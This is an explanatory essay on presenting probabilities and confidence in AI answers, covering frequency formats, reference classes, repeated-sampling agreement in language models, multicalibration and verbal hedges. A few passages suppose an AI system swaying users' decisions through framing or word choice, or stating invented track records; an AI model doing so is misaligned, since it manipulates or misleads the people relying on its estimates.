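The trial is still relevant despite the reply, because many people had been recommending simple frequencies under the name "natural frequencies". *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* (2005) gives "a one in five chance" as an example of a natural frequency, cites Gigerenzer for its superiority over "a 20% chance", and advises doctors to tell patients that a treatment works "in eight patients out of ten". After the Cochrane review appeared, Understanding Uncertainty's *"Official": it does matter how risk statistics are presented*, written by a statistician on a University of Cambridge website, illustrated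 the review's finding by rewriting a 5% risk of a side effect as one person in 20. Even Cochrane's plain-language summary explains "frequency" with a simple one, 100 of 1,000 people who break a hip. Woloshin and Schwartz had therefore tested the advice as doctors often heard it. A developer who read that natural frequencies work best and made a chatbot say "7 in 10" would also be mistaking a simple frequency for a natural one.

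An earlier trial seems to conflict with this. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) suggested that natural frequencies were likely to be the best way to present the effects of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. But the trial was about decisions to take statins, and a format that helps people decide may not be the one that produces the most correct answers on a test.

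### The reviews of 2025

The best evidence on single chances comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviewed research published through 2020 on presenting health figures to patients and the public. It found 316 articles about probabilities. The reviewers broke each study into "findings", each being the effect of one comparison between formats on one outcome for one kind of task. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that compares three formats on three outcomes and so yields nine findings. The project used the term "natural frequencies" only in Gigerenzer's strict sense, which prevents a repeat of the confusion of 2011.

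Two experts scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, considering sample size, statistical methods, the fairness of the comparison and the quality of the measures. They left findings that scored 4 or lower out of their conclusions. They then graded the evidence for each conclusion:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | Two or more findings that largely agree, at least one of them highly credible |
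| Moderate | Moderately credible findings that largely agree, or more credible ones that agree less well |
| Weak | A single highly credible finding, or several moderately credible ones that agree only in part |
| Insufficient | Too few credible findings, or findings that contradict each other |

Under these rules, a rating of "insufficient" does not mean that the formats are equally good. A large trial that nobody has repeated can rate no higher than "weak".

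Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, cover 218 findings from 99 articles on how well people find, remember, rank, classify and calculate with single chances. They judged most of the evidence insufficient. Of their 13 conclusions about ways of presenting numbers, six rest on weak evidence and seven on insufficient evidence. On memory, one study found slightly better recall with counts, another found the reverse, and a third found no difference. On calculation, three findings favoured percentages over counts, several showed no difference, and one favoured counts with a common denominator.

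Readers often need to compare two chances, for instance when an AI system gives the chance of a side effect with and without a drug. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 53 findings from 32 papers on such comparisons. They found strong evidence that people calculate a difference more accurately from counts per 100 or 1,000 than from other number formats. The evidence that people answer questions about differences better with percentages is weak and comes entirely from Woloshin and Schwartz's trial.

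These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, since 25% minus 5% and 25 in 100 minus 5 in 100 are the same subtraction. Part of the explanation may be that not all the studies behind the strong grade used percentages for comparison. Some used the 1-in-X format, which makes subtraction much harder. The questions may also matter. Ancker and colleagues mention calculation questions that asked people to turn a percentage into a count per 1,000, a step that readers of counts can skip. The evidence seems too mixed to prefer either format for differences in general, but an AI system can avoid the problem by doing the subtraction itself.

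An AI system should then give the difference in absolute terms. In Cochrane's example, a drug lowers the risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%, which is an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points or a relative reduction of 50%. People understood the two descriptions about equally well, but the relative one made the benefit seem larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and was more persuasive (by 0.66). *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), which covers 205 findings from 84 articles, also reports strong evidence that relative differences make an effect seem larger.

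The main results for numbers are as follows.

| What the reader does | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finds or remembers one chance | No clear winner among percentages, counts and 1-in-X | Insufficient |
| Picks the larger of several chances | Counts per 100 or 1,000 may be better than 1-in-X | Weak |
| Calculates with several chances | Counts with the same denominator are better | Strong |
| Judges how large a chance seems | 1-in-X seems larger, while percentages and counts seem alike | Strong |
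| Answers questions about a difference | Percentages may be better than counts | Weak |
| Calculates a difference | Counts per 100 or 1,000 are better | Strong |

All of this research concerns health, and the project excluded studies of professionals. The chance that a chatbot's answer is wrong differs in kind from the risk of a side effect, and an engineer reading an AI system's reports differs from a patient. Distortions caused by a number's format probably also affect people who read an AI system's estimates, but the studies don't show this directly.

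### Why 1-in-X is a poor choice

The clearest result about single chances is that 1 in 5 seems larger than 20% or 20 in 100. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), 16 of 22 findings showed this effect, though two of the 16 did so only for some probabilities and some emotional conditions. The other six showed no effect. The effect was one of only three influences on health behaviour or intentions with at least moderate evidence, along with anecdotes and whether outcomes were described as gains or losses.

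Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, call the effect small but consistent and say it does not seem to be more common among people with low numeracy. They advise against using the format in decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked that advice against all 1,119 findings on probabilities and found strong support for it.

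The 1-in-X format also makes chances harder to compare, because a larger number means a smaller chance. If one answer has a 1 in 8 chance of being wrong and another has a 1 in 12 chance, the reader has to remember that 12 is the better figure. With "12 in 100" and "8 in 100", the larger number is the larger risk. The evidence in the review is weaker than Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker's unqualified statement that 1-in-X makes it difficult to find the larger of two chances. Two highly credible findings showed an advantage for counts with a shared denominator, but two others showed no difference between the formats. One of those two also showed that 1-in-X worked better than percentages for this task.

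Using the 1-in-X format in warnings to counter excess trust in AI systems would make every answer seem riskier, including those that deserve trust. Designers also couldn't know how much of the excess trust the format would remove, because studies of perceived chance measure only whether a number seems larger or smaller, not whether the reader's impression is accurate.

Using 1-in-X for a confident answer also means stating the chance of being wrong, so "80% likely to be right" becomes "a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong". The reviews found moderate evidence that such changes affect choices about health. People choose a gamble over a sure outcome more often when the options describe deaths than when they describe lives saved, even though the numbers are equivalent. An AI system that switched between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong could therefore affect users' decisions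 even if its confidence stayed the same.

### Numerators, denominators and alarm

Counts, unlike percentages, let readers focus on the numerator and neglect the denominator. Ten errors in 200 answers is the same rate as 1 in 20, but the 10 may stand out more. The mistake is worse when the rates differ. An AI system with 10 errors in 200 answers (5%) is more reliable than one with 4 in 50 (8%), but someone who compares only the 10 and the 4 will choose the wrong system.

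Several results in the reviews fit this account. In one small study, people remembered counts out of 100 or 1,000 better than counts out of 5,000 or 10,000, mostly because they forgot the large denominators. In another, people were poor at ranking diseases from most to least common when the denominators differed. Similarly, there is strong evidence that a 4% chance seems larger when it is shown as a row of four coloured figures than when the same four figures appear among 96 white ones.

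But neglect of the denominator cannot fully explain these results. A reader who looked only at numerators would find 20 in 100 more alarming than 1 in 5, but the studies show the opposite, so the number 1 must have some effect of its own. For counts with larger numerators, the remedy is to use the same denominator throughout, so that the numerators alone give the right order. Four findings, all at least moderately credible, showed that people calculate better when denominators match.

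Experts disagree about whether counts sound more alarming than percentages. Bonner and colleagues cite experiments in which counts made risks seem higher, especially to people with low numeracy and possibly when the percentages were small. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that percentages and counts per 100 or 1,000 seem equally large, with no significant difference in any of five fair comparisons. Both could be right if the effect occurs only in less numerate readers and disappears in the average. The five comparisons measured how large the chance seemed, not how worried people felt, so "20 in 100" could still be more frightening than "20%". Any general difference in perceived size is probably smaller than the one that the 1-in-X format produces.

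In a large study, people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each additional decimal place, up to three. Extra decimal places also made the chance seem larger, although the effect did not increase steadily. If an AI system computes a 19.87% chance of error, it should write 20%.

### Giving both a percentage and a count

If neither format is clearly better, an AI system could give both: "There is a 20% chance that this dose is wrong (20 in 100)." Readers could use whichever they prefer. The percentage is a single figure that is easy to compare with others, and readers can think of the count as 20 cases out of 100. Adding the count takes only a few words, and it uses the same digits as the percentage because the denominator is always 100.

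The evidence gives little support to combining percentages and counts. In Woloshin and Schwartz's trial, people who saw percentages alone were better at finding a chance in the table, and at answering questions about differences, than people who saw both. Bonner and colleagues conclude that combining the two appears to have no advantage, though they cite only one publication. In the studies of calculation, combined formats generally made no difference. Giving both formats therefore seems to clutter a table slightly without helping most readers.

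That result may not apply fully to a chatbot's one-sentence statement. The tables in the trial contained many figures, and giving each one in two formats made the page dense. They also paired percentages with counts out of 1,000, so readers had to recognize that 2% and 20 in 1,000 meant the same thing. "20% (20 in 100)" avoids both problems. It may be harmless, but there is no good evidence that it helps.

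Adding a picture to a number has more support. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that people calculate better from numbers and graphics together than from either alone. Five findings favoured the combination and three showed no benefit. The picture should show the whole group, because in one pair of experiments, adding a picture of only the affected people made questions about the chance harder to answer.

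The best argument for adding a count is that it makes the writer say what is being counted, because "20 in 100" prompts the question "100 what?" and "a 20% chance" does not. But a writer can name the group just as well with a percentage. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, recommends either "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" or "10% of those with pre-diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%". A chatbot can do the same with one figure by saying "about 20% of answers like this one are wrong".

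Very small chances are the main exception. Some evidence suggests that people find 0.1% harder to understand than 1 in 1,000, perhaps because they have trouble with the decimal point. However, 1 in 1,000 is also in the 1-in-X format. Writing it as 10 in 10,000 avoids that format, but people find the larger denominator harder to understand and remember. If an AI system reports several rare risks together, counts out of 1,000 are probably the best compromise, because the shared denominator keeps them easy to compare.

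## What a frequency counts when an AI answers one question

When a chatbot says "about 20% of answers like this one are wrong", readers have to decide which answers are like this one. A single-event probability, such as "there is a 20% chance that this dose is wrong", doesn't refer to other answers, so readers supply their own reference class, often without noticing. Weather forecasts show how much their choices can differ.

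### A 30% chance of rain

In 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. People picked the best and the worst of three readings:

- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists intend the reading about days. When conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases, so tomorrow may well stay dry. The readings about region and time both imply that rain is certain.

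Two thirds of the people in New York chose the days reading, and about a quarter chose time. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third chose days. People there chose time most often, and most often called days the worst reading. Familiarity with such forecasts explains little of this. Dutch media had used percentages since 1975 and Greek media did not use them at all, yet people in both Amsterdam and Athens did not understand them well. People who had lived with these forecasts for a larger share of their lives chose days only slightly more often (a correlation of 0.2). Some people gave other readings, for example that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

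The same paper describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every 10 people who took the drug had such a problem, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Both sides agreed on the number, so neither had a reason to ask what it meant. He discovered the misunderstanding only after he had switched to giving the number of people out of 10 and noticed that his patients seemed more at ease.

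In the rain study, however, the misreadings hardly affected what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for those who chose the "days" interpretation, 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". People have probably learned from experience what to do when the forecast is 30%, whatever they think it means. Someone who is hearing about a side effect for the first time, or who is new to a chatbot's percentages, has no such experience.

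The survey may also have made people look more confused than they were. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) reports that Americans found the phrase "days like tomorrow" hard to understand and picture. The researchers replaced it with a reading about the share of tomorrow's forecasts that contain rain, where "forecasts" means computer simulations of the weather. Of the people who chose one of the listed readings, 67% chose this one, compared with 53% who chose the "days like tomorrow" reading in an earlier study. But in a pretest, 29% of people thought the new phrase referred to forecasters' opinions. The final test did not list that mistake as an option, so some of the 67% may have made it.

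Gigerenzer and colleagues say there is a simple remedy, which is to always state the reference class. According to *Not as gloomy as we thought*, earlier attempts to do this with other formats and explanations improved people's understanding slightly or not at all. Stating the class makes a statement's meaning definite, but readers may still misunderstand it.

### Four readings of "7 in 10"

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The dose is 250 mg. Of 10 answers like this one, 7 are right." The 10 could be any of the following.

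| What the 10 are | The statement in full | What someone must have counted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same stated confidence | "Of the answers that I give at 70%, 7 in 10 are right." | Right and wrong answers at 70%, on all subjects |
| Answers to similar questions | "Of my answers about drug doses, 7 in 10 are right." | Right and wrong answers about doses |
| Repeated attempts at this question | "In 7 of 10 attempts, I arrive at 250 mg." | The model's own attempts |
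| People like the user | "For 7 in 10 patients like you, 250 mg is the right dose." | Patients |

The choice of class affects what the user should do next. If the uncertainty is about the contents of the guideline, the user can resolve it by reading the leaflet. If the guideline dose is 250 mg for most people but lower for the 3 in 10 whose kidneys work poorly, the leaflet won't resolve it and the user needs a kidney test. Designers can't assume that users will guess the intended class, because participants in experiments on AI advice have interpreted "85% confident" in conflicting ways.

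### Agreement among repeated attempts

Repeated attempts are the easiest of the four to count, because nobody has to know the right answer. But the count describes only how the model behaves, and a model that has learned an outdated guideline can keep repeating the old dose.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model is wrong when it repeatedly gives the same answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of cases on this test, the full-sized GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less consistently and was about as accurate.

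GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the participants wrote their own prompts, but Ding found the same pattern in a smaller test with one fixed prompt. Agreement still correlated positively with being right in all 12 comparisons, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

Larger models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 random attempts and also gives as its default answer. On science exam questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger share of the bigger models' mistakes therefore could not be detected by checking whether their answers agreed.

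Written reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3. The same model can answer with or without reasoning first, so any difference must come from the reasoning. In all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

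Reasoning also made the model right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of its attempts were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user is better off with the reasoning model, but when that model is wrong, its attempts are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model made a self-consistent error on a question, a large Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Ding found that GPT and Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least for the two smaller Claude models in the test. These results are compatible because shared errors can be rare and still more common than chance would explain. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence than agreement among one model's repeated answers, although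 the two models' errors are not independent.

A chatbot that has only counted its own attempts can truthfully write, "I arrived at 250 mg in 14 of 20 attempts," but it has no basis for writing that 14 of 20 such answers are right.

### Calibration within groups

A count of right and wrong answers can also mislead if it mixes easy and hard questions. For example, a model's 1,000 answers at 70% confidence might be half about geography and half about drug doses.

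| Subject | Answers at 70% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Drug doses | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Both | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

Suppose a model states 70% confidence in 1,000 answers across two subjects, and 700 of them are right. The model is perfectly calibrated at 70%, but "7 in 10 answers like this are right" is true only of the two subjects combined. If half the answers about drug doses are wrong, someone who asks about a dose and reads "70%" has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer. At that risk, calling the pharmacist is worthwhile if a wrong dose would be more than twice as bad as the trouble of calling. At the 30% risk implied by the stated confidence, a wrong dose would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. A user for whom it would be three times as bad will therefore skip a call that was worth making.

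Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. A model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of American states, yet be perfectly calibrated overall. They argue that ordinary calibration is too weak a guarantee for language models because people use one model for such different tasks.

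Calibration within groups is stricter, because stated confidence must match the share of right answers in each group separately. For every stated confidence c and every group g,

p(right | stated confidence is c, and the question belongs to g) = c

Groups can overlap, since a question can be about medicine and also be in Spanish. Calibration within many overlapping groups at once is called multicalibration. Detommaso and colleagues describe a way to approach it:

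1. Collect answers that people have marked as right or wrong.
2. Find the group and confidence level with the largest error, giving more weight to common combinations.
3. Raise or lower the stated confidence there by the size of the error.
4. Repeat until all the errors are small.

In the example, the procedure would raise the model's confidence to 90% for geography and lower it to 50% for doses. The model's answers would stay the same, but its Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.17.

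Someone has to define the groups, because questions to a chatbot don't come with labels. Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts either by having an algorithm cluster similar ones or by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a decision tree to search for subgroups in which the model is similarly overconfident or underconfident. Both approaches improved the confidence scores.

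However, better scores are not always easier to explain. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) points out that what such a guarantee means to a user depends largely on how the questions are grouped. A user can understand a class such as "my answers about drug doses", but a cluster found by an algorithm may have no name. The chatbot can then state a better number but can't tell the user which answers the number covers.

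### The reference class problem

A question about a child's dose of an antibiotic belongs with questions about doses, about children and about antibiotics, and the model's accuracy may differ between these groups. Dividing the questions more finely does not identify one correct group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of a single case depends on how one classifies it, and there may be no good reason to prefer one classification.

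*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we count everyone, 10% if we count Scouts and 33% if we count Canadians. These particular totals imply that Alfred paid, since otherwise 9 other Scouts and 2 other Canadians would have paid, which makes 11, but the problem remains with less revealing numbers. Using the narrowest class doesn't solve it, because that class contains only Alfred.

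Checking more groups cannot remove the problem either. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) proves that for any model that makes mistakes, we can define a group containing only the cases it gets wrong, and the model is not calibrated within that group. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. Hu is writing about fairness, in particular the claim that a risk score means the same for people of different races if it is calibrated within each race. But each person also belongs to many other groups in which the score may not be calibrated. Likewise, a chatbot's "70%" may be calibrated for drug doses in general but not for children's doses.

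Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about systems that make many predictions. Suppose two models pass every check so far but often differ by more than 5 percentage points. The developer splits the cases where they differ that much by which model gives the higher figure, and takes the larger set. In that set, the models' average predictions differ by more than 5 points, so at least one average must be more than 2.5 points from the true share. Once the developer knows the outcomes, they can correct the faulty model, which lowers its Brier score. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so after enough corrections the two models must agree on most cases.

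Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 examples would be enough to bring the predictions of two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other in 95% of cases. Two well-tested models therefore need not disagree about large numbers of users. But Roth and Tolbert accept that the method cannot settle the probability for any one person, such as the user reading the chatbot's answer.

### Whether a single answer has a probability

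Some philosophers and statisticians think that the search for the right class shows that a single case has no probability. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) separates theories in which probability belongs to groups from those in which it belongs to individual events. Frequentism is the best-known theory of the first kind. Applied to a chatbot's answer, the frequentist argument runs as follows.

1. A probability is the share of cases in some class that have a certain feature, or the share that would have it in an endless series of trials.
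2. A single answer is simply right or wrong, so taken by itself it has no share other than 0% or 100%.
3. The answer belongs to many classes with different shares.
4. "There is a 70% chance that this dose is right" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker names a class.

Subjectivists start from a different definition.

1. A probability is a degree of belief that someone holds, given certain information.
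2. People have such beliefs about events that happen only once. Someone who thinks that rain has a 30% chance would as soon take 3 dollars now as a promise of 10 dollars if it rains.
3. A person can hold such a belief without having counted similar cases.
4. "I am 70% sure that this dose is right" is therefore complete without a class.

Each argument follows from its definition, so the dispute is mostly about which definition is useful. The frequentist definition makes statements easy to check, but it gives little help to people facing a unique decision. Dawid quotes Barack Obama, who called the intelligence before the raid on Osama bin Laden's house "a 55/45 situation". Obama had to weigh the odds without a series of similar raids to count.

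The subjectivist definition allows such statements but doesn't specify which degree of belief to hold. A person who knows the model's records on doses, on children and on antibiotics still has to decide how much weight to give each. Partly for this reason, Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that subjectivists face their own version of the reference class problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a degree of belief does not solve the problem, because the hard question is which facts should constrain the belief.

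Subjectivists treat a probability as somebody's degree of belief, and it is unclear whether an AI system has beliefs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that a model's reported confidence is not a reliable sign of what it believes, if it believes anything. Repeated sampling might be a reliable sign under certain conditions. The probabilities a model computes for its next words are also hard to interpret, because they apply to pieces of text and not to claims. "I am 70% sure" may therefore mean less from a chatbot than from a doctor, unless the chatbot's track record supports it.

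To see what each side would let an AI system write, suppose a user asks who will win the next American presidential election.

| Statement | Frequentist | Subjectivist |
|---|---|---|
| "Given the polls so far, I am 70% sure that she will win." | No, because it names no class | Yes |
| "Of 200 political events that I put at 70%, 140 happened." | Yes, if the record exists | Yes, as evidence about the system |
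| "She wins in 7,000 of 10,000 simulated elections." | Yes, as a count of simulations | Yes, as a reason for a belief |
| "In 7 of 10 elections like this one, she wins." | Only if someone has counted them | Only if someone has counted them |

The last statement is the hardest to justify, though it is also the most tempting because it seems to follow the advice to use counts. Presidential elections are so rare that there have not been enough to test a forecaster, as Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. An AI system can point to its record on political events in general, but the user then has to judge how similar a presidential election is to those events.

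A count can also describe imagined outcomes. Dawid describes a graphic that shows a risk as a set of "possible futures", coloured red where the event happens and green where it doesn't. He thinks treating these futures as real is closer to science fiction than to science, but that the picture can help people grasp a number. A young woman in Athens had the same idea when Gigerenzer and colleagues asked about the rain: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." An AI system can write, "Imagine 10 ways this election could go. I expect her to win in 7 of them." Readers can tell from the word "imagine" that nobody has counted actual outcomes.

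### The size of the record

A frequency based on a real count can still mislead if it leaves out the number of cases. A model that has been right in 18 of 20 answers about drug doses and one that has been right in 180 of 200 both have a record of "90%" or "9 in 10". But by a standard method (the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval), the first record is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from 68% to 99%, and the second with 85% to 94%.

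Ferson (2019), in *Communicating probability with natural frequencies and the equivalent binomial count*, proposes using the denominator to show it. An analyst who has calculated an uncertain risk looks for the count, "k out of n", that would leave about the same uncertainty. The ratio shows how large the risk is, and a small n signals that the estimate is rough. (Ferson calls these counts natural frequencies, but in the strict sense they are simple frequencies.)

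For a rough version of the calculation, let p be the estimate and s its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off. A record of n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), so the equivalent number of cases is

n = p(1 − p) ÷ s²

If a model estimates a chance at 70% with a standard error of 14.5 percentage points, the equivalent sample size n is 0.21 ÷ 0.021, or 10, so the equivalent count is 7 out of 10. With a standard error of 4.6 points, the count is about 70 out of 100.

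Ferson showed more than 300 online participants customer ratings of sunglasses to test whether people understand such counts. Participants preferred a pair that 66 of 198 customers had rated excellent to one that 2 of 6 had, although both shares are one third. They also tended to prefer "50 out of 100" to "50%", but showed no such preference for "2 out of 4" over "50%". They evidently noticed the denominator and took a larger one as a sign of reliability.

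Unlike the ratings in that test, which described customers, an equivalent count doesn't describe real people, so a user who reads "7 out of 10" will reasonably assume that 10 cases exist. Equivalent counts also conflict with the advice to keep denominators the same, because risks backed by different amounts of evidence would have different denominators and be harder to compare. The proposal seems better suited to analysts who know the convention than to chatbot users, unless the chatbot explains it, for example by saying "My evidence is about as strong as 10 past cases would be."

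Without such an explanation, a count implies that someone has kept a record, and it misleads readers if nobody has. The small forecasting model's 93% forecasts, for example, came true only 70% of the time. Wording such a forecast as "I put this at 93%" would have been overconfident, but "Of 100 forecasts like this, 93 come true" would have been a false statement about the past. Scaling up a small record also misleads readers, because "900 of 1,000" has the same ratio as "18 of 20" but suggests fifty times as much evidence.

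An AI system with a record of checked answers can state its accuracy rate and the size of the record separately: "About 90 in 100 of my answers about drug doses are right, judging from 200 that pharmacists checked." The denominator of 100 makes the rate easy to compare with others, and the 200 shows how much evidence there is. A system without such a record should use a percentage and say that its accuracy has not been checked: "I would put this at 70%, but nobody has checked how often I am right about doses."

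## Words such as "likely" and "I'm not sure"

An AI system with no record of checked answers can still write "I would put this at 70%", but most people in its place would choose a word. A verbal probability is a word or phrase for a chance, such as "likely", "doubtful" or "almost certain". Doctors, intelligence analysts, climate scientists and chatbots all use them. They are easy to write, but two readers may take the same word to mean very different numbers.

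### The world, the speaker and the bare hedge

Uncertain wording can describe the world, describe the speaker, or merely leave room for error.

| Wording | What it describes | Level of probability |
|---|---|---|
| "It is likely that the dose is 250 mg." | The world | Around 70% for many readers |
| "I'm not sure, but I think the dose is 250 mg." | The speaker's knowledge | Some doubt, but no clear level |
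| "The dose may be 250 mg." | A possibility | None |

Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that belief and doubt require a person, whereas things "can" or "could" happen whatever anyone thinks. Readers seem to notice the difference. In a study Teigen reviews, people who explained why they were a certain percentage "confident" mentioned their knowledge, memory or skill. When they explained why an outcome was a certain percentage "likely", they more often mentioned frequencies and other things beyond their control.

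The user can find the right dose in a leaflet or ask a pharmacist, so "I'm not sure" is useful because it lets the user know that someone else may have the answer. Nobody can look up whether the drug will give this user a headache, so "a headache is likely" is better. Some words, such as "certain", can express either kind of uncertainty. Teigen describes people who were "70% certain" that a runner would win a race but said of the same outcome that "it is 60% certain". If readers expect this difference, an AI system that switches between "I am" and "it is" may seem to change its estimate when it has not.

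In an early experiment with an AI system, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared first-person and impersonal hedges in a search assistant. Duan, Liu and colleagues cite it in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) as evidence that the phrasing of a hedge changes how much people rely on a system and trust it.

Bare hedges such as "may" are hard to interpret because speakers use them for several purposes. Teigen cites research on doctors who call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and "probably" malignant when they are quite certain. Patients often recognise this as tact, but those who take the words literally are misled. If a chatbot adds "may" to every sentence out of caution, its users cannot tell which sentences are doubtful.

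### How widely readers differ

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Several reviews concluded that each person uses such words consistently, but other studies dispute this because the meaning shifts with context. A single person's reading can also cover a wide range. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, report that "possible" spans 63 percentage points for some physicians. According to Teigen, people have translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%.

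People disagree more about what negative words mean than about what positive ones mean. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public to read sentences from American intelligence reports and estimate the numbers the writers had in mind. The standard deviation of the best guesses, a measure of their spread, was about 13 percentage points for "likely" and "very likely" and about 21 for "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

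Positive and negative words can lead to different decisions even when they stand for the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. An AI system could therefore steer its users through its choice of words without misstating any probability.

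The best evidence that words can mislead in one direction comes from medicine leaflets. In 1998 the European Commission proposed a set of words to describe how common side effects are. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomized trials in which people read either one of these words or a number and then estimated the chance of the side effect.

| Word | Official meaning | How much higher people's estimates were with the word than with a number |
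|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10 points |

People who read numbers also tended to overestimate the chance, but by less. They were more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the drug. In the trials that reported accuracy, between 9% and 50% of them gave the correct figure, even though they had read it.

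Two British research groups ran all ten trials, mostly with imaginary prescriptions. Few people would call something "common" if it happens to 2 in 100 patients, so part of the effect must come from the odd official meanings in this particular list. But Büchter and colleagues doubt that better words exist for small chances. In one study, people took "rarely" to mean 7.5% and "almost never" to mean 9.9%. An AI system reporting a chance of 1 in 1,000 has no word that most readers will take to mean anything so small.

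### The case for words

People who defend verbal probabilities usually accept that the meaning of these words varies. Their first argument is that words are natural. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, note that children learn "maybe" at about four and a half and "percent" at about eight. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* adds that writers can adapt words to any level of understanding and that most people remember them easily. van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, call words an efficient way to express probability.

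Defenders also think words are more honest. A doctor who thinks a patient has the flu may have no basis for choosing 70% over 65% or 75%, and "likely" avoids implying that much precision. Teigen describes a principle from the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten that a statement should be as precise as the knowledge behind it.

People's behavior fits this principle. Juanchich and Sirota asked 55 people to help someone with a quiz. When the helpers lacked knowledge, for example about whether Reynes is a village in France, they expressed their uncertainty in words 83% of the time. For dice and cards, where they could work out the chance, they used words 36% of the time. In a later experiment, people saw the exact chance on a pie chart in every case, and the difference nearly disappeared (42% against 41%). People seem to choose words largely because they don't know the exact probability.

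Listeners often prefer numbers. In one study that Juanchich and Sirota cite, 45% of people said they usually preferred to give their opinions in words, but 70% preferred to receive numbers. But patients in another study split almost evenly, with 35% preferring words and 32% preferring numbers.

Dhami and Mandel conclude that words serve the speaker better than the listener. A forecaster who gave an event "a small chance" loses less credibility when it happens than one who called it "doubtful", even if both had the same probability in mind. They also reject the idea that words are better for people with low numeracy, because numerate people interpret words more consistently too.

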